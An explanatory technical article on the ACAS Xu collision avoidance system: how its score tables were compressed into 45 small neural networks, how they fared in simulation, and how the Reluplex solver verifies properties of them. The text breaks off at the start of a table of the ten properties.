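# The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks as a test case for neural network verification

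## The collision avoidance system, its tables and the 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses turning advice by looking up scores in tables. Even a thinned-out version of those tables takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the older certified computers that many aircraft carry. Around 2016, a group at Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began compressing an early version of the tables into neural networks, eventually producing 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The published standard for ACAS Xu still uses tables, but computer scientists adopted the networks as a test case for neural network verification, which uses formal methods to prove statements about every output a network can produce. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe the networks as among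 the field's first applications and a catalyst for it.

### From rules to tables

Flight planning and air traffic control are the main means of keeping aircraft apart. A collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection and is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. It tracks nearby aircraft and advises a manoeuvre if it predicts a collision. The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the one it must avoid is the intruder. Engineers measure safety mostly by counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Counting NMACs lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point. The usual estimate is that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision.

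Airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS, since the 1990s (the current generation is TCAS II). It uses hand-written rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and compares the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance with fixed thresholds. If both are too small, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after an assumed pilot delay of five seconds, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. Then it picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that leaves enough room. Many more rules handle exceptions. According to Sydney Katz and colleagues, this made TCAS hard to change because a small edit can shift collision risk and false alarms in ways that are difficult to predict. They also report that nuisance alerts increased as air traffic grew.

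The ACAS X family replaces the rules of TCAS with a table of numbers that a computer optimises in advance. ACAS Xa, for large airliners, advises climbs and descents, and Xo adds special modes to Xa. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reported simulations in which Xa cut the probability of an NMAC by about 20 per cent compared with TCAS version 7.1. ACAS Xu serves unmanned aircraft, sXu small unmanned aircraft and Xr rotorcraft. Unmanned aircraft often climb poorly, so Xu combines restricted vertical advisories with turn advisories, and the 45 networks deal only with the turns.

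### How the scores get into the table

The designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made in sequence under uncertainty. The model consists of states (where the two aircraft are and how they are moving), actions (the advisories), probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and rewards or penalties. The penalty is large for an NMAC and small for an alert or a reversal of an earlier alert. The probabilities allow for an intruder that accelerates at random and a pilot who responds late.

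Dynamic programming then fills in the scores on a grid of states, working backwards from the moment of possible collision. In the notation of Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, each step applies the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here Q(s,a) is the score of action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of reaching state s′, and γ is a discount factor. The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average score of what follows, assuming the best choice at every later step.

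To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose an NMAC has a penalty of 100 and an alert has a penalty of 1. If the probability of an NMAC is 0.05 without an alert and 0.01 with an alert to turn left, the expected penalties are 5 and 1 + 1 = 2, so the system should alert. If both probabilities are ten times smaller, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.1, so the system should not alert.

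All of this happens offline. In flight, ACAS Xu only finds the grid point nearest to the current state and reads off the scores. Because its sensors are imperfect, it does this for several weighted guesses at the true state and averages the results.

### Seven inputs and five advisories

Seven variables describe an encounter in the horizontal logic. The ranges below come from property 7, the broadest of the ten properties of the networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove in *Reluplex* (2017).

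| Input | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Range: distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| tau (τ) | Time until loss of vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 s |
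| a_prev | Previous advisory | One of the five advisories |

Both angles are measured counter-clockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. Turning does not change altitude, so the designers kept the table small by reducing the vertical information to a single variable, tau, the time until loss of vertical separation. The previous advisory is an input because without it the system might tell a pilot to turn left, then right, then left again.

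The five possible outputs are clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0.

Each score in the published networks is a cost, and the aircraft receives the advisory with the lowest score. The literature uses both signs. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the same kind of table with rewards, where the highest score is best. Anyone who applies that convention to the published networks will select the worst advisory instead of the best.

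### Why there are 45 networks

The early table had 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. Julian and colleagues first trained a single network on all seven inputs to reproduce those scores. That network was small enough to store, but evaluating it took about fifty times as long as a table lookup. They therefore divided the grid by previous advisory and tau and trained a separate, much smaller network on each piece. With five previous advisories and nine values of tau, this produced 45 networks, only one of which has to run for a given state.

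Tau may not have been the right variable to divide by. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) stored the advisories exactly, in a branching structure of yes-or-no questions, and let software choose the order of the questions. The software put the questions about tau last, which the researchers took as a sign that tau has little influence on the advisory.

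Each network is named N with two indices. The first index gives the previous advisory, in the order COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, and the second gives tau. N₂,₃ is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a tau of 5 seconds. It takes the remaining five inputs and returns five scores. If strong left has the lowest score, the ownship turns left at 3 degrees per second, and the next decision comes from one of the nine networks whose first index is 4.

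Inside, each network alternates between weighted sums and a very simple bend. The bend is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. With x₀ as the inputs and L hidden layers, the whole network is

$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i x_i + b_i) \quad (i = 0, \dots, L-1), \qquad \text{scores} = W_L x_L + b_L$$

where training sets the weights W and the offsets b. The published networks have six hidden layers of 50 units, hence 300 ReLUs each. (Where Guy Katz and colleagues write of eight layers, they count the input and output as well.) That comes to 13,305 weights and offsets per network and just under 600,000 for all 45, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes apiece. The 2018 article by Julian and colleagues gives 45 units per layer, so it does not describe the published files exactly.

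### What a verifier is asked

A simulation can run millions of encounters and still miss one that goes wrong, whereas a verifier checks a whole region of inputs at once. The user supplies a network, a region (usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input) and a condition on the outputs. The region and the condition define a property, which holds if every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition.

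The tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* shows how to check the networks with CAISAR, a program that passes properties to several verifiers. The tutorial's first property requires the COC score to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 ft away and far slower than the ownship. The networks use rescaled values, so in the file the limits on the intruder's distance become 0.6 and about 0.68, and the 1,500 becomes about 3.99. When the property was checked on N₁,₁ with a ten-minute limit, the verifier Marabou ran out of time, and another, nnenum, returned "Valid". The other usual results are "Invalid" and "Unknown".

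A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see what happens inside. Guy Katz and colleagues use one with a single input x and the equations

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Their text calls the output identical to the input. The equations give y = |x|, which equals x only when x is not negative, but their example uses only such values. Suppose the property is that y stays below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. A verifier searches for an x in that interval that makes y 0.5 or more. It finds x = 0.5, so the property is false. Such an input is called a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

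The property that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1 is true, but a quick method fails to prove it. Taken separately, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the method only shows that their sum is at most 2, even though the two neurons are never large together. Splitting the interval at zero fixes this. For x from 0 to 1, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1. The property therefore holds for every number in the interval.

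A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. The quick method above is sound, since its bound of 2 is true, but incomplete. Splitting makes it complete for this small network, but larger networks can have too many cases to check. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, so n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, and no computer could go through them all one by one for 300 ReLUs. Guy Katz and colleagues prove that their procedure is sound in exact arithmetic, but their program uses rounded numbers for speed, and they acknowledge that it therefore loses the guarantee of soundness.

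These examples are open-loop because they examine a single network evaluation. An aircraft receives a new advisory about every second, and each one changes the geometry for the next decision and may change which network makes it. Closed-loop analysis follows repeated decisions together with the motion of both aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer call the open-loop properties of the prototype networks "sanity checks", since a network can pass them all and still steer an aircraft into an NMAC over the course of half a minute. Three years after *Reluplex*, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) still described the 45 networks as lacking a proof that no collision can happen from any starting position.

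### Four systems with similar names

Papers often use "ACAS Xu" to mean any of several things, the first of which is the standard. RTCA (2020), the American standards body, published it as DO-386 in December 2020, in two volumes and 1,935 pages. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, released *ED-275 Vol. I* (2020) a few days later. The second volume of DO-386 describes a module that tracks traffic and a module that chooses the advisory, so the tables are one part of a much larger system. As of the 2025 guide from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, no ACAS X variant other than Xa and Xo was approved for European airspace.

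The prototype networks approximate only an early version of the standard's horizontal tables. HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are separate systems that Julian and Kochenderfer built and released because parts of ACAS X were still under development and not public. They call the two systems "notional examples" inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. Each has its own networks and small tables, and the tables take a few minutes to solve.

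| | Standard ACAS Xu | Prototype networks | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Tables | 45 networks | Tables and 40 networks | Tables and 9 networks |
| Advisories | Turns, climbs and descents | 5 (turns and COC) | 5 (turns and COC) | 9 (vertical and COC) |
| Inputs per network | – | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLUs per network | – | 300 | 125 | 125 |
| Best score | Lowest cost | Lowest | Highest | Highest |

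HorizontalCAS has three inputs because it fixes the speeds, at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. A safety proof for it therefore covers only that pair of speeds, whereas the prototype networks accept speeds up to 1,200 ft/s. Its advisories are also looser. A strong turn may be from 2 to 4 degrees per second, and COC allows turns of up to 1.5 degrees per second in either direction. In VerticalCAS, tau is instead the time until horizontal separation is lost. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) computes it as the distance between the aircraft minus 500 ft, divided by the closing speed, so an intruder 10,500 ft away and closing at 500 ft/s has a tau of 20 seconds.

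Definitions vary even in careful work. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses the 40 HorizontalCAS networks but describes tau as the time to the closest point of approach, which can differ from the time to loss of vertical separation. The tables have changed too. Those that Boniol and colleagues compressed have ten values of tau and nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, compared with 24 million in the early table (a fifth of its 120 million). When a prototype network disagrees with tables like these, some of the disagreement may come from the change of table rather than from the compression.

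## Compressing the tables into networks, and testing them in simulation

The dynamic programming behind ACAS Xu produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The designers reduced these by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly, which left the table of 600 million numbers, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Modern hardware can hold this easily, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted the system to run on old hardware. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough. Memory is still tight in newer equipment. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives a figure of 512 megabytes for the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer.

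### The alternatives to a network

Engineers working on ACAS Xa had already found that they could store each score in two bytes instead of four with no appreciable loss, but that only halves the table. They had also merged blocks of states with identical scores, which was enough for Xa but not for the much larger Xu tables.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) compared two stronger methods, a neural network and origami compression. Origami compression folds the table along its symmetries. It splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and current advisories, and subtracts from each the lowest score across all values of tau. Many of the 25 then look alike, and tables for left turns nearly mirror those for right turns. The method keeps one table for each group of similar tables, and an adjustable tolerance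 sets how similar they must be.

With a strict tolerance, origami kept 15 distinct tables and changed the best advisory in only 0.34 per cent of states, but the result took up 813 megabytes. With the loosest tolerance, it kept one table and changed the best advisory in 11.6 per cent of states. The result still took up 173 megabytes, above the 120-megabyte target.

Standard machine learning methods did no better. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so it was barely better than always guessing the average. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes still chose the wrong advisory in more than 6 per cent of states. Image compression would have saved storage but not working memory, because the computer would have had to unpack the whole table in flight.

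The network had seven inputs, six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which took up 2.4 megabytes. Training took four days on four graphics processors. The network's typical error was 0.923, and the advisory it ranked best differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of states.

The often-quoted compression factor of 1,000 is the table's 600 million numbers divided by the network's 600,000 parameters. The group chose the layer sizes to give roughly that many parameters, so the factor was a design decision. The finding was that a network of that size could copy the table as well as it did. The group measured the 2 per cent figure at the same grid points it had used for training. This makes sense for compression, where the aim is to reproduce a known list, but it doesn't show what the network does between the points.

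### Why squared error ranks advisories badly

The network has to approximate the scores of all five advisories in each state, rather than learn only which one is best, because ACAS Xu averages the scores over several estimates of the true state and combines them when there is more than one intruder. The network must also give the best score to the same advisory as the table does.

Networks that predict numbers are usually trained to minimise squared error, which penalises an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so whether the network overestimates or underestimates a score can change which advisory ranks first.

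Two networks can have the same squared error even if only one of them selects the right advisory. Suppose, with invented numbers and higher scores being better, that the table gives strong left −10.0 and weak left −10.5. One network predicts −10.4 and −10.2, so its errors are −0.4 and +0.3, and it wrongly selects weak left. Another predicts −9.6 and −10.8, so its errors are +0.4 and −0.3, and it correctly selects strong left. Both networks have a total squared error of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

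The group's solution was an asymmetric loss, which punishes errors far more heavily when they push the scores towards a change of order. Julian and Kochenderfer later wrote it out as a formula for their own open-source systems. Let e be the network's score minus the table's score, N the number of advisories and c a constant, which they set to 40. The loss for one advisory in one state is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} c\,(N-1)\,(e^2 + |e|) & \text{for the best advisory, if } e < 0 \\ c\,(e^2 + |e|) & \text{for any other advisory, if } e \ge 0 \\ e^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

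Each state has one best advisory and N − 1 others, so without the factor N − 1 the others would dominate. The term |e| gives the loss a clear slope even when the error is small, where the slope of e² is close to zero. The two compression papers describe the same idea without the |e| term. For networks whose scores are costs, the signs are reversed, so the heavy penalties apply to overestimating the cost of the best advisory or underestimating the cost of another.

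In the example, with five advisories, the network that picks the wrong advisory now has a loss of 160 × 0.56 + 40 × 0.39 = 105.2. The other network's loss is still 0.25.

Where the table called for a turn, a network trained with plain squared error gave the same advisory only 72 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 90 to 94 per cent for one trained with the asymmetric loss. Even with the asymmetric loss, the error rate for turns was 6 to 10 per cent, well above the overall 2 per cent. Both rates can be correct only if COC is the table's advisory in roughly two thirds of its states or more, so the overall rate understates how often the network errs in the states where the system has to act.

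The loss also does little to keep the other advisories in order. Julian and colleagues found that the network changed the order of the five advisories in 38 per cent of states, and changed the top two in 24 per cent. Misordering the lower-ranked advisories does no harm when the system only picks the best one for a single state, but they can affect the result when it adds up scores over several states or several intruders.

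### From one network to 45

The single network was too slow. One evaluation took only 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but the system may need hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories, and it runs on a much slower computer. It may face 30 intruders at once, with several possible states for each, and it also looks ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last.

Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, or deleting the connections with the smallest weights and retraining the rest. In image recognition, other researchers had removed 90 per cent of a network's connections without harm. In this network, the error rate had already doubled when 60 per cent were removed, and removing that many would not have saved much time because a network with missing connections needs extra bookkeeping. So the group trained the 45 separate networks, each about a fiftieth of the size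 of the original, to cancel the fiftyfold slowdown. Each took about two hours to train, and computing an advisory now took 3 per cent less time than a table lookup.

Splitting saved time but not memory. The 13,305 weights and offsets of each published network are made up as follows:

| Part of the network | Weights | Offsets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 5 × 50 = 250 | 50 | 300 |
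| Five steps between hidden layers | 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 | 5 × 50 = 250 | 12,750 |
| Last hidden layer to outputs | 50 × 5 = 250 | 5 | 255 |
| Whole network | 13,000 | 305 | 13,305 |

At four bytes per parameter, each network takes about 53 kilobytes and all 45 take 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's 2.4 gigabytes. A limit of 120 megabytes would have allowed networks fifty times larger, and probably more accurate, but the running time kept them small.

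Later projects compressed the tables more and lost more accuracy. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues replaced an early ACAS sXu table of about 2 gigabytes with 50 networks totalling 792 kilobytes. They report a compression factor of 2,600 and the correct advisory in 94.4 per cent of states. For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer report replacing a 1.22-gigabyte table with 103 kilobytes of networks, with 94.9 per cent accuracy. These networks handle only intruders in level flight, while the table covers 39 vertical rates. The compression factor is about 300 relative to the matching slice of the table and about 12,000 relative to the whole table.

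### What the simulations measured

The group also compared the systems in simulation, because agreement with the table is only a means to an end. Such a study starts from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come near each other. According to Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation*, the models for crewed aircraft are Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another, and most of them come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their developers fit them to flight tracks recorded by radar and other sensors. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe how the simulator then moves both aircraft, passes their positions through a sensor model, runs the collision avoidance logic to determine whether to issue a command, and records how the encounter ends.

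For the first comparison, the group ran the table and the single large network through more than 1.5 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, each weighted by how likely it is in real airspace. The second used 10 million encounters and the 45 small networks. By then the engineers had retuned the table because it too often produced split advisories, in which the system announces COC mid-encounter and then has to alert again. The results of the two comparisons are not directly comparable, since both the encounters and the table had changed.

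| Encounters | Logic | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Table | 15.46 | 55.5% | 0.74% | – |
| 1.5 million | Single network | 12.72 | 53.1% | 0.69% | – |
| 10 million | Retuned table | 14.72 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 10 million | 45 networks, first version | 18.46 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| 10 million | 45 networks, second version | 15.64 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
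| 10 million | 45 networks, final version | 14.51 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The alert rates are high because they are measured per encounter, and most of the encounters were near misses. Julian and colleagues warned that the network's lower alert rate might not hold in a broader mix of traffic.

The single network had 18 per cent fewer NMACs than the table, and fewer alerts and reversals. But the first set of 45 networks had 25 per cent more NMACs than the retuned table, even though plots of its advisories had looked much like the table's. Julian and colleagues traced the problem to two features of the scores.

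The table takes at least 15 points off the score of "clear of conflict" (COC) when the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if both flew straight on. This penalty is meant to keep the system from ending an alert too early, but it creates a sharp-edged band in the scores. A small ReLU network is a continuous function, so it copies such edges poorly, and training it to fit them also made it less accurate elsewhere. The second version left the penalty out of the training data and subtracted it afterwards with a short geometric formula.

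The other was a set of online costs, adjustments ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight so that engineers can tune the system without recomputing the table. One of them makes COC and weak turns less attractive after a strong turn. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the rest, so these adjustments no longer changed the network's choice the way they changed the table's. For the final version, the group added the online costs before working out which advisory the loss should treat as best.

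The final system combines a set of networks with conventional code that changes their scores, so a proof about the networks alone would not establish which advisories the aircraft receives.

Neither paper gives error bars. As a rough check, if all encounters counted equally, the 10 million would include about 1,472 NMACs with the table and 1,451 with the final networks. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by nearly 40, so a difference of 21 is no evidence that the networks are safer. The actual uncertainty depends on how the encounters were weighted and how often the two systems failed in the same ones. The final networks appear to have done about as well as the table on NMACs, with somewhat more reversals and fewer split advisories.

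These results do not apply directly to the prototype networks that researchers later verified. The 2 per cent disagreement and the 1.5 million encounters come from tests of the single network of 2016. The 10 million encounters come from tests of networks with 45 units per layer, for which the journal article gives no overall rate of agreement. Outsiders could not easily check the prototype networks against the tables. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the training data as unavailable, and its experiments used the networks' own outputs at random inputs instead.

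### How a copy can beat the original

A network trained to imitate the table could avoid more collisions than the table itself because the table is only defined at its grid points. Between those points, the system uses the nearest one, so its advisories change abruptly halfway between neighbours, even if the scores imply that the change should come earlier or later.

Two neighbouring grid points might lie 10,000 and 14,000 ft from the intruder (the numbers are again invented). At the nearer point, turning scores 3 points higher than COC, and at the farther one, COC scores 2 points higher than turning. The table switches between them at the midpoint, 12,000 ft. A straight line through the two score differences crosses zero at 12,400 ft, so a smooth function would start the turn 400 ft earlier, or half a second earlier at a closing speed of 800 ft/s. If the 3 and the 2 were swapped, it would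 start the turn 400 ft later than the table. Smoothing places the switch according to the scores, so it can make alerts earlier or later.

Small shifts of this kind can grow over an encounter. In one simulated case from the 2016 paper, both systems advised a left turn, but the network did so sooner, and the ownship passed in front of the intruder. The table's later alert led to a late change of direction and an NMAC. In a case from the journal article, the network alerted seven seconds before the table.

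Julian and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's better interpolation. This is plausible, but they did not compare the network with a table that interpolates linearly between its points. A compressed table can also have fewer NMACs simply because it is more cautious than the original. One of the lossier origami tables disagreed with the original in 6 per cent of states but had 16 per cent fewer NMACs, mainly because it alerted in 65 per cent of encounters instead of 55.

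### What a risk ratio hides

Aviation engineers usually summarise such simulations with a risk ratio. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), in a report on encounters with several aircraft, defines this as the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. In another report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested version 7.1 of TCAS on 500,000 sampled encounters and found a risk ratio of 1.59 per cent when both aircraft followed their advisories, which means the system removed more than 98 per cent of the risk in those encounters.

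A risk ratio is a good measure of average benefit, provided that the encounter model resembles the real airspace. But it adds together two kinds of failure. In some encounters the aircraft would have had an NMAC anyway and the system fails to prevent it. In others they would have passed safely and the system steers them into an NMAC. Engineers call the first unresolved and the second induced. If R, U and I are the probabilities of resolved, unresolved and induced NMACs, then

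$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{U + I}{R + U}$$

Two systems can have the same risk ratio even though few pilots would consider them equally good. In a set of encounters where 1,000 would end in an NMAC without any system, one system might fail to resolve 100 of them and cause no new NMACs. Another might fail to resolve only 20 but cause 80 new NMACs in encounters that would have been safe. Both would have a risk ratio of 10 per cent.

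Running every encounter twice, once with the system and once without, separates the two. Chludzinski (1999) did this for TCAS by comparing each result with the "planned encounter", the one that would have taken place without TCAS.

Neither compression paper reports a simulation without a collision avoidance system, so readers cannot calculate a risk ratio from them, let alone the share of NMACs that were induced. The papers also don't report how many NMACs occurred with the network but not with the table. If the encounters were weighted equally, the first set would include about 232 NMACs for the table and 191 for the network. The network might have prevented 41 of the table's NMACs and added none, or prevented 141 and added 100. The papers show individual encounters in which the network did better than the table, but none in which it did worse.

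Sampling also gives little weight to rare situations, so a network's bad advice in a small region that the encounter model almost never produces will barely change the average. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than random sampling to steer a simulator towards the most likely path to a chosen event, such as an NMAC. This is a much better way to find failures, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none. For such a proof, Julian and colleagues pointed to formal methods, particularly Reluplex.

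## Proofs about single decisions with Reluplex

Reluplex is a program that searches a region of inputs for one that violates a property. If it rules out every input in the region, it has proven the property. Guy Katz built it at Stanford with colleagues including Julian and Kochenderfer, who had helped create the networks. The name is short for "ReLU with Simplex", which refers to the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities.

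Earlier tools made for this purpose could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Other methods handled larger networks by limiting what they checked. One considered only regions small enough that no ReLU switches on or off inside them. Another checked a finite set of points and assumed that nothing went wrong between them.

The problem is hard in a precise sense. Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete by showing that a ReLU network can encode a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

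$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

This gives 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if all are false. With n clauses, the results add up to n only if the puzzle is solved. A method that quickly settled every question about every ReLU network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that. But this concerns the worst case, and the questions people ask about real networks may be much easier.

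### The network as equations and pairs

A ReLU network is linear except for its ReLUs. Reluplex gives each hidden neuron two variables, b for the weighted sum it receives and f for its output. The weighted sums become linear equations, and Reluplex keeps a separate list of the pairs of variables that must satisfy f = max(0, b). A prototype network becomes 305 equations in 610 variables, plus 300 pairs.

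The solver looks for a violation, so it is given the property's limits on the inputs and the reverse of its condition on the outputs. Property 3, for example, requires that COC does not have the lowest score. CAISAR's tutorial writes this as "y₀ ≥ y₁ or y₀ ≥ y₂ or y₀ ≥ y₃ or y₀ ≥ y₄", where y₀ is the score of COC. In a violation, y₀ is lower than all four other scores, which is a single set of linear inequalities. Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score. Any of the other four advisories could violate it by scoring lower, so the solver must rule out four cases.

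### Repairing one fault at a time

The network with two hidden neurons from the first section shows how the search works. In Reluplex's form, it is

$$b_1 = x, \qquad b_2 = -x, \qquad y = f_1 + f_2$$

with the pairs f₁ = max(0, b₁) and f₂ = max(0, b₂). Katz and colleagues ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. The solver sets every variable to zero and then repairs one fault at a time:

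| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

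The last row is a genuine run of the network. The input 0.5 gives the output 0.5, so the answer is yes.

Each row relies on the simplex method. The solver keeps its equations in a tableau, in which each equation is solved for one variable. It can directly change only the variables on the right-hand sides, and those on the left are then recalculated from them. Such a change is called an update. To change a variable on the left, the solver first rearranges the equation to move that variable to the right, which is called a pivot.

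The third row uses the equation for y, which the solver stores as a = y − f₁ − f₂, where a is an extra variable that must be zero. Raising y to 0.5 also sets a to 0.5. The solver pivots to get f₁ = y − f₂ − a and then updates a to zero, which raises f₁ to 0.5.

At this point all the equations and limits hold, so the ordinary simplex method would stop and report a solution. Reluplex then checks the pairs and finds that f₁ is 0.5 although b₁ is 0. It can repair a broken pair by changing either b or f to match the other. The main idea of the method is to let the pairs be wrong for a while, so that the solver doesn't have to decide in advance which ReLUs are on.

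The search can also end without a solution. If a variable is outside its limits and no variable on the right-hand side of its equation has room to move in the direction that would help, the current limits contradict each other.

### When repairs go in circles

In the third row, the solver could just as well have raised f₂ instead of f₁. It would then have raised b₂ to 0.5 to repair the second pair, which would have forced x down to −0.5, below its lower limit. Moving x back to 0 would also have brought b₂ back to 0 and broken the second pair again, so the solver could have repeated these steps forever.

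Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits the problem in two when a pair reaches five repairs, a limit that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. In this example, the ReLU is active in one half (b₂ is at least 0) and inactive in the other (b₂ is at most 0, so f₂ is 0). The active half has no solution because it requires x to be at most 0 and the original limits require x to be at least 0, so x is 0 and y cannot reach 0.5. In the inactive half, only f₁ can raise y to 0.5, and the solver finds the same answer as before.

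Splitting every ReLU in advance would also work, and the proof that Reluplex is complete relies on this, but it would again produce 2ⁿ cases. Reluplex instead splits ReLUs only when needed, so most are never split.

### A proof by tightening bounds

To prove a property, the solver has to rule out every input, and it does much of this by tightening bounds. If an equation expresses a variable as a sum of others, the limits on those others imply limits on the variable. Writing l and u for lower and upper limits, the rule for an upper limit is

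$$x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_i \le \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, u(x_j) + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, l(x_j)$$

and the rule for a lower limit swaps l and u.

Suppose x may now be anything from −1 to 1, and the question is whether y can reach 1.1. As in the first section, f₁ and f₂ each lie between 0 and 1, which alone would allow y to be as high as 2. But the solver can also work backwards from the output:

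1. If y is at least 1.1 and f₂ is at most 1, then f₁ is at least 0.1.
2. A positive f₁ means that the first ReLU is active, so b₁ and x are also at least 0.1.
3. Then b₂ is at most −0.1, so the second ReLU is inactive and f₂ is 0.
4. So y equals f₁, which is at most 1. This contradicts the assumption that y is at least 1.1.

This proves that y never reaches 1.1, without the split at zero that the first section used.

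The same thing happens on a larger scale in the prototype networks. Each split narrows the limits on one neuron, which narrows the limits on others until many can only be active or can only be inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs settled all the rest. The solver also identifies which split caused a contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver undoes the eighth, seventh and sixth together without exploring their alternatives.

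To see how much the special treatment of ReLUs helped, Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Each question was whether a particular score could reach a particular value. CVC4 and Z3 answered none of the eight, Yices and MathSat two each, and Gurobi three. Reluplex answered all of them, in between 2 and 93 seconds. The answer was yes every time, so the comparison didn't test whether the solvers could prove that no such input exists. Gurobi may also have been at a disadvantage because its version of the problem used a very large constant to switch each ReLU on and off, which tends to give such a solver loose bounds.

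### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, that their alerting regions are uniform, and that strong turns do not appear when tau is high. They turned these aims into ten properties. In the table below, distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. An input not listed for a property may take any value in its range. The lowest score is the best.

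| No. | Situation | Input limits | Required output | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
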